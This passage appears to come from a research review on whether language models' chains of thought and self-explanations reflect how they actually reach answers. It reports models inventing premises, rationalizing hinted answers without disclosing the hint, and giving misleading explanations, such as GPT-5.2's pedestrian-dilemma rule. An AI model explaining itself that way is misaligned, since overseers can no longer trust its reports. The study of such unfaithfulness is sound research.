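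Cox and colleagues argue that the invented premises fit the wrong answers too well to come from general confusion, and that the contradictions show that the answer bypassed the written reasoning. But when another model sorted a sample of 200 flipped answers, 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow. Only 47 had a false premise that supported the answer, and 40 had true premises with a conclusion that did not follow.

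Another limitation is that the researchers steered the model at every token after the prompt, including the answer itself. A contradiction may therefore mean only that the steering changed the final token directly. The experiment shows that this direction can influence an answer, but not that the activation before the reasoning determined the answer in runs without steering. If the steering changed how the model represented Ada and Mel, an invented premise could even be an accurate report of that changed representation.

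The effect was much weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested. The probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there, steering had little more effect than a random push. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on their written text. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* also reports that steering made models from three families invent supporting reasoning, and that reasoning written for an answer already chosen was less common on step-by-step mathematics.

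### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer through the whole chain of thought in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point they predicted the final answer in three ways: by applying a probe to the activations so far, by making the model answer immediately, and by having a separate monitor model identify which answer, if any, the text so far had indicated.

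On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began with low accuracy and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the course of the reasoning. A value near 0 means they rose at about the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, where the two accuracies rose at almost the same rate. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, a much smaller drop. The measure ignores any constant gap in accuracy, and the probe was still somewhat more accurate than the monitor on the hard questions.

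On the same MMLU questions, smaller models also had smaller gaps between the probe and the monitor, particularly early on. How much reasoning comes after the answer therefore seems to depend on how hard the question is for that model.

Boppana and colleagues call the text "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in it after the probe can already predict the answer with high confidence. In one example, the question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one option a probability above 90% before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary from Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, adds that "performative" does not imply deception.

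A high probe reading can still change as the model checks alternatives. In a question about Python, the probe rose to about 90% for an answer that would have been right in version 2 of the language. The text then turned to version 3, where the rules differ, and both the text and the probe reading shifted to another option.

But such reversals must have been uncommon on MMLU. The researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and took the probe's answer. This saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy, so most of the text they cut was not needed to get the answer right.

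Expressions of doubt were more informative than the rest of the text. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's reading started at 90% or more and stayed there. These responses contained 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realizations or reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. This roughly twofold difference does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that these moments occurred "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts. They also did not reliably occur close to a shift in the probe's reading.

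### Motivated and aligned answers

A model that reaches an answer early may have got it from knowledge or from a hint in the prompt. In the hint experiments, researchers could identify a hint's influence only by running the question again without it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, use that second run to label each response:

| Answer without the hint | Hinted option | Answer with the hint | Label |
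|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | Motivated |
| B | B | B | Aligned |
| A | B | A | Resistant |

A reader who sees only the hinted run can recognize the resistant answer because it differs from the hint, but the motivated and aligned answers look the same. Both come from the same kind of context and lead to the same action, and in either case the chain of thought may argue for B on its merits. They differ in what the model would have answered without the hint.

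Mirtaheri and Belkin tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions, hinting at every option in turn. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the same prompt gave the same answer each time. For two of the three kinds of hint, they discarded responses containing words such as "hint" or "expert". They then trained probes to distinguish motivated answers from aligned ones, and compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.

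Probes that read the activations before any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano with the full text. Probes that read them at the end of the reasoning did better, by a clear margin for the Qwen and Gemma models and a smaller one for Llama. In one case, a model switched from A to B after a hint in the prompt's metadata and argued for B without mentioning the hint. The probe gave a score of 0.954 that the hint had motivated the answer, while GPT-5-nano judged that it had not.

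Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested the early probes on a harder task, distinguishing motivated answers from both aligned and resistant ones. The AUC was 0.65 to 0.82, well above chance, but the probes would still raise many false alarms.

The comparison does not show that activations reveal more than a good reader could find in the text. GPT-5-nano is a small model working from written instructions, whereas the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples. Knowing the right answer also helps with the task, because a model that agrees with a hint would more often have chosen that option anyway when the hint is correct. A stronger monitor could therefore do well by solving the question, and the probe may partly be detecting the model's own assessment of whether the hinted option is correct. Mirtaheri and Belkin do not establish which features their probes rely on or whether those features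 influence the answer.

"Aligned" means only that the answer would have been the same without the hint. The model could still have copied B from the hint without working on the question, even though it would have reached B by itself. Larry's trip to the barber's shop is similar, because either of two desires could have been enough to send him.

### Information that a probe can read but the model may not use

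A probe can predict a model's answer without detecting a decision. If a prompt about a 1945 battle mentions an iPhone, a simple program that counts words could predict the answer "anachronism", and a probe may rely only on the same words. Cox and colleagues do not compare their probes with such a program.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, make this comparison for a model that reads a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Before Qwen3-8B had written any reasoning, a probe of its activations predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, so the activations added little. For a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, the probe reached 0.997 and the classifier 0.621, so a probe could read that version's decision before it produced any text.

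The probe's AUC for the ordinary model stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning and rose only at the end, reaching 0.976 after the reasoning was complete. Mendi and Bent conclude that the model forms its decision while reasoning. But a chain of thought often states its conclusion near the end, and the activations then carry information about the words already written, so the probe may only be detecting the stated conclusion.

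Mendi and Bent raise this objection themselves about another result. They used a probe to identify the model's reason for speaking, such as correcting a factual error. At the end of the reasoning, the activations matched the model's stated reason more closely than the correct one. Most of this match was absent before the reasoning, so the later measurement can't confirm that the model had the stated reason all along.

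The better evidence that the reasoning text mattered comes from changing it. Cutting the reasoning in half altered many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler altered even more, so much of the effect came from disrupting the expected format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved the decisions back towards the original ones, so the content had a modest influence of its own. The early probe result also did not fully carry over from the short reconstructed conversations to full ones, where the activations before the reasoning contained some extra information about the decision.

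Information can also be easy to read from a model's activations without affecting its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin could recover the hinted option from the final activations of Qwen and Gemma more than 86% of the time, even when the answer did not follow the hint. In Qwen's middle layers, on one set of questions, recovery fell from 99% at the start of the reasoning to near chance halfway through, then rose to 95% at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. That may be right, but a model also needs to represent the hinted option in order to reject it.

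*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) examined Coconut, a model that reasons in hidden states instead of text. Its hidden steps seemed to show it searching several paths through a network of linked facts at once. The same pattern appeared in a comparison model that lacked Coconut's mechanism for passing hidden states from step to step. Removing Coconut's hidden steps barely changed its accuracy on this task, from 98.0% to 97.8%, but reduced its accuracy on arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7%. So Coconut did not need its hidden steps to solve the linked-facts task, even though the search pattern appeared in them.

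### Following the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A probe can show that an answer is present without showing how the model reached it. Researchers use *circuit tracing* to try to follow the computation. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the network from *features*, units that each respond to something a person can often recognize, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how features influenced one another on the way to the next token, and removed the weakest links. To test the graph, they suppressed or inserted features in the original model, as in the experiment that replaced Texas with California.

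The trigonometry problem asked for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and the model worked backwards from a suggested answer of 4. In the graph, the suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 led to the 0.8 that the model gave as the cosine.

When a similar problem used the square root of 0.64, which is also 0.8, in place of the cosine, the graph showed that the model calculated the root, as it claimed. Two chains of thought could contain the same step, 5 × 0.8 = 4, even though the model calculated the 0.8 in one and guessed it in the other. A reader might suspect the cosine because it is hard to calculate mentally, but could not tell from the wording of the step whether the model had calculated it.

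When the model added 36 and 59, one route through the network estimated the rough size of the total, while another used the final 6 and 9 to determine that the total ended in 5. Together they gave 95. Afterwards the model described the schoolbook method, which it had presumably seen explained many times. Nisbett and Wilson's participants seem to have done something similar when they explained their judgments using shared theories of what influences people.

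These are among the most detailed demonstrations that a model's explanation was false. But each graph covers only one prompt, and the substitute network only approximates the original. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are all successes, so they show that models give false explanations but not how often.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

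A *circuit* is a part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. If each behaviour had exactly one circuit, finding it would settle which explanation was correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether each behaviour has only one circuit, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

One network had only six neurons between its inputs and its output. It had learned the logical function XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several ways to compute it:

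(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas always give the same output, so a network's behaviour is not enough to tell which one it uses. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 of them reproduced XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logical steps, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

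This first result may be less serious than it sounds. With so few neurons, the 85 circuits must overlap heavily. Running a circuit alone, like a reconstruction test, shows only that the circuit is sufficient to perform the task.

In a second search, Méloux and colleagues used interventions to test two candidate formulas. They looked for neurons that might hold each formula's intermediate results, such as the value of "A or B", then swapped those neurons' activations between runs and checked whether the output changed as expected under the formula. They found 159 ways of matching a formula to the neurons that passed every test, including at least one for each formula. Passing every test therefore did not identify a single method of computation.

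Larger networks generally had more circuit readings. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but say that anyone who expects the problem of multiple readings to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

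In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found a related problem in three small language models. The questions took two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 influential neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. The models then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases, compared with none when 12 random neurons were replaced.

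Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. This was more common when the model had been less confident in its original answer. When both subsets could change the answer, that effect could not identify either one as the place where the model computed it.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how an intervention can misleadingly suggest that neurons store knowledge, in this case about capital cities. Setting 12 neurons to zero weakened a model's preference for the correct capital by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. However, the 12 neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question, and swapping in values from a different question changed almost nothing. The model needed those neurons to be active, but Yavuz found no sign that they carried information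 about any particular city.

Different circuits are not always rival explanations. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a simple copying task, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of their performance. The search method had apparently picked out different parts of one redundant mechanism, rather than separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

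*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports circuits that differed in what they did as well as in their connections. Researchers therefore have to test whether two circuits are interchangeable before treating them as one explanation or two.

Méloux and colleagues describe two ways to respond when several explanations remain. Researchers can set stricter criteria, for example that an explanation also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Preferring the simplest circuit did not single one out in their experiments. Alternatively, researchers can accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the model, as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who wants to know whether a model's account of what it did is accurate can accept the second response only if the remaining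 explanations agree on that point.

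## Testing whether explanations predict behaviour in new cases

If an explanation states the criterion a model used, reading it should help someone predict what the model will do when the case changes. Suppose a model judges that a patient has heart disease and cites the patient's age. A reader would expect a different verdict for a much younger patient with the same test results. If the verdict stays the same, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

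The *simulatability* of an agent's behaviour is how well a reader can predict it, and researchers measure how much an explanation improves the reader's predictions. An explanation that leaks the answer helps less in this test than in a reconstruction test, because the reader has to predict a different action from the one explained.

### Measuring the gain

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a common procedure. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts how the model will answer the changed version. The reader then sees the model's explanation of its original answer and predicts again. The first prediction matters because similar questions often get the same answer, so a reader will often be right even without an explanation.

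Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the two accuracies into a *normalized simulatability gain*, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a reader predicts 80 of 100 changed cases correctly without explanations and 86 with them, the NSG is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3, meaning the explanations removed 30% of the reader's errors. For a reader who improved from 60 to 66, the NSG would be 0.06 / 0.40 = 0.15. The score is negative if the explanations make predictions worse.

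Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The seven public datasets included records of patients, employees and bank customers, as well as moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a vehicle should hit. They turned each record into a short description with a two-option question, then paired it with another real record that differed in at most two features. This gave 7,000 pairs. Five language models acted as the readers.

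Every model's explanations improved prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 37%). Average NSG ranged from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on a diabetes dataset, and some combinations of model and dataset showed no detectable gain.

Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because no one can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest achievable NSG for two models by asking them the same questions repeatedly. A reader who always knew the most likely answer would have reached 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The explanations reached about 35% for each, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

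### A rule that changed with the pedestrians

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five readers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

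A rule against intervening cannot explain both choices, but a preference for sparing women can. But Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer to each version. Asking each version many times would show whether GPT-5.2 reliably spares the women or is close to indifferent and happened to answer this way.

Mayne and colleagues suggest that the other misleading explanations arose mostly because the models had trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task. These explanations did not generally look like attempts to hide a prejudice. When the models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference.

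### Does a model explain itself better than an outsider?

Any sensible explanation might help a reader predict a model's behaviour, even if it draws on no special knowledge of that model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They also chose readers from outside both families.

| Family explained | NSG with self-explanations | NSG with outside explanations |
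|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better than the outside model's explanations for every model family, even when the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have *privileged access*, or information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. This result meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard of doing better than an observer.

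But the advantage is small. Outside explanations gave 88% to 95% of the benefit, so a writer could provide most of it knowing only the answer and what such decisions usually depend on. Some of the remaining benefit may come from reasoning that a model wrote before answering and the outside writer never saw. That can't explain Gemma 3's advantage, since Gemma 3 doesn't write such reasoning, but its advantage was also the smallest, at 1.7 points.

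### People gain confidence more than accuracy

The readers in that study were all language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well. They asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to altered versions of yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" The explanations raised participants' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% (14 more correct predictions out of 700), an NSG of about 5%. Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

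People did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question, and worse when it contained a convincing detail that did not settle the answer. In one case, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that it would also call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how an explanation can lead someone to a wrong prediction.

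Language models reading such explanations gained much more, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These models could leave questions unanswered, so part of the gain may have come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, the model reader's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Gains measured with model readers are therefore a poor guide to how much people will benefit.

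A language model used as a reader can also ignore the explanation and answer the question itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier had got half of the cases wrong, so a reader that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, readers scored above 70% with no explanations or examples, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. A small gain in accuracy may therefore mean that the explanation was uninformative or that the reader did not use it.

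Hiding the category names prevents this but creates another problem. When Poché and colleagues replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", the best-scoring explanation simply associated Class_0 with "surgeon". Readers could learn from it what the label meant, but not how the classifier worked.

### Surprising behaviour is harder to explain

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour whose causes were less obvious than the role of age in heart disease. They collected models' responses to real users' prompts, had an AI agent pick out unexpected responses, and edited the prompts to find out what had caused them.

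In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short function, randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number below the first input and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The original names had apparently led the model to treat 10 as a maximum.

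Karvonen and colleagues then gave readers a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of the five readers predict this. Training the models on the results of earlier investigations made their explanations more specific but often wrong. The new explanations helped the weakest readers but misled the strongest, which could already predict well from the conversation.

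Descriptions of the model's activations did not help either. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted how edits would affect Gemma with an AUC of 0.814 from the conversation alone, and 0.808 to 0.812 with any of three tools for reading activations. Descriptions from one of these tools, a natural language autoencoder, often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 3 of the 479 cases where it did.

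Mayne and colleagues got better results with a task where the question listed the relevant factors and their importance was easy to guess. Nisbett and Wilson's participants also did better when the influence was obvious.

Karvonen and colleagues also ran a stricter test of privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour, then trained each on the same evidence about the other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The outside models in Mayne and colleagues' test had no such training, so part of the self-explanation advantage in that test may come from facts an outsider could learn by observing the model. The two studies also used different tasks and models, and another group found a self-knowledge advantage for Qwen and Llama, the same pair Karvonen and colleagues tested, in a hint experiment.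 The evidence for privileged access is mixed, and the effects found so far are modest.

### Planting preferences and asking about them

Researchers can check a report more directly if they know the criterion because they put it there. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, was always shopping for a condo. The options differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for every feature. The character chose the option with the higher total:

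w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂ + … + w₅ · x₅

Here x₁ to x₅ are the option's features on a common scale and w₁ to w₅ are the character's weights. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices per character without ever showing them the weights. They then used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it was using, and asked it in separate conversations to report them.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
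|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights used and guesses by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The models could not have relied on common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They also could not have inferred the weights from their choices, which were not in the conversation. After training, their accuracy was close to the correlation of about 0.8 that Morris and colleagues had found in people.

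Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the models to describe his tastes, without their having to check what drove a particular choice. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, similarly distinguish stored self-knowledge from monitoring. For example, people can correctly say that they are left-handed without observing which hand they are using.

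Singh and colleagues also show that a model can appear to have self-knowledge when it is using information in the question. In an earlier experiment, researchers sorted sentences by the activations they produced in a model, and the model learned to predict the categories from examples. Simple classifiers given only the input did at least as well, so the model could have made its predictions without monitoring its activations.

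Trained self-explanations can track changes in a model's behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that a model's explanations could match its current behaviour better than they matched the original model's behaviour. In a controlled test on Qwen3-8B, this happened only when at least 70% of the training explanations agreed with what the model currently did.

### Looking for a shared cause

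Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the planted-preference experiment on open models so they could examine the models' internals. They distinguish a report that is accurate from one that is *grounded*, meaning it arises from the process it describes.

Qwen3-32B learned to follow the planted preferences before it learned to report accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the planted preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, the correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained on reports. Smaller Qwen models learned to make the choices without becoming accurate reporters.

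Atkinson and colleagues suspected that the preferences had moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the network that produce reports could use them. They trained 32 pairs of small add-ons, with one in each pair built on the early version of the model and the other on the late version. Both add-ons in a pair learned the same new character's preferences and chose well, but only those built on the late version reported accurately. The researchers then estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two patterns of contribution had an average similarity of 0.34 in the add-ons that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others.

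In the accurate reporters, the parts that mattered most for one task also reproduced much more of the add-on's effect on the other task. This supports the idea that choices and reports drew on the same stored preferences. But every accurate reporter was built on the version with more training, so the comparison alone can't separate accuracy from other effects of that training. The scores also overlapped too much to classify individual models. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score may be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through an unrelated process.

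Planted preferences may be unusually easy to report. They are five fixed numbers that the model learned through repeated, narrow training, whereas ordinary behaviour can depend on a detail such as an input's name. Karvonen and colleagues note that narrow training often leaves clear traces in activations, which may be why tools that had found planted traits did not help with natural behaviour.

Plunkett and colleagues also tested preferences they had not planted, using 100 new characters. After training on reports about the planted preferences, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is evidence that the training generalizes, but common sense could influence both the choices and the reports in this test, a possibility that random weights had ruled out for the planted preferences.

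### Why the hint experiments look worse

An explanation can be informative on average and still leave out an important cause. A model might approve loans based on income but also approve any application containing a secret code. If one in every 100 applications has the code and an income too low for approval without it, an explanation that mentions only income lets a reader predict the other 99 decisions correctly. If the reader would have predicted 80 correctly without the explanation, the NSG is 0.19 / 0.20 = 95%. A hint experiment would test only the application with the code, where the explanation leads the reader to the wrong prediction.

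The hint experiments also use causes that a model might have been trained not to disclose, or that don't fit the usual form of an answer. When Karvonen and colleagues asked the original Qwen3-8B why it had given answers that a hint had changed, it mentioned the hint in 1% of cases about personal conflicts and 9% of cases on an academic test. There was no clear reason for Mayne and colleagues' models to misreport how they used a patient's age, so those results don't show how informative explanations would be when there is such a reason.

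### Different processes with the same predictions

Even a perfect score would not show that an explanation is true. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease from age, but its explanation cites cholesterol. If every older patient in the test also has higher cholesterol, the explanation will predict every diagnosis. The test would expose the mistake only if it included a case such as a young patient with high cholesterol.

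Sometimes no new case can show which explanation is true. Two explanations of a network that computes XOR, each citing a different but equivalent formula, would both predict the network's outputs perfectly, whichever formula it uses. A true explanation can also score zero for improving a reader's predictions if the reader could already predict everything it implies.

The verdict also depends on what evaluators take the explanation to claim. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a loan application has two faults, either of which would make the bank refuse it, and the explanation names one of them. If a test removes the other fault, the bank still refuses, so the named fault was sufficient. But the bank also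 refuses when only the named fault is removed, which shows that this fault was not necessary.

Lenders in the United States must tell refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose those reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. They start with the profile of an approved applicant and change one factor at a time to the refused applicant's value. They average each factor's effect over every possible order of changes, then list the factors with the largest averages.

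Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors that affect an applicant's risk score. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. In half of the possible orders of adding the factors, the short history comes before the heavy credit use and adds nothing. In the other half it comes after and adds 4, so its average contribution is 2. The same is true of heavy credit use.

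| Factor | Average effect | Reduction if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent inquiries. That is correct if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest average effects. But correcting either of the other two factors would lower the score more, so the notice leaves out the most useful information for someone who wants to qualify next time.

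Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is not always better. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this method gives neither fault any weight. The result also depends on which approved applicant is used for comparison. A refused applicant may fall short of someone who barely qualified only on missed payments, but fall short of someone who qualified easily on everything.

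Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the notice should guide these choices. They favour comparing the applicant with someone who barely qualified, because the notice should explain why the lender refused the application rather than approving it. They leave open how to treat factors that act together, which can matter to the applicant. If the heavy credit use in the example was a clerical error, correcting it would lower the score by 4, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.
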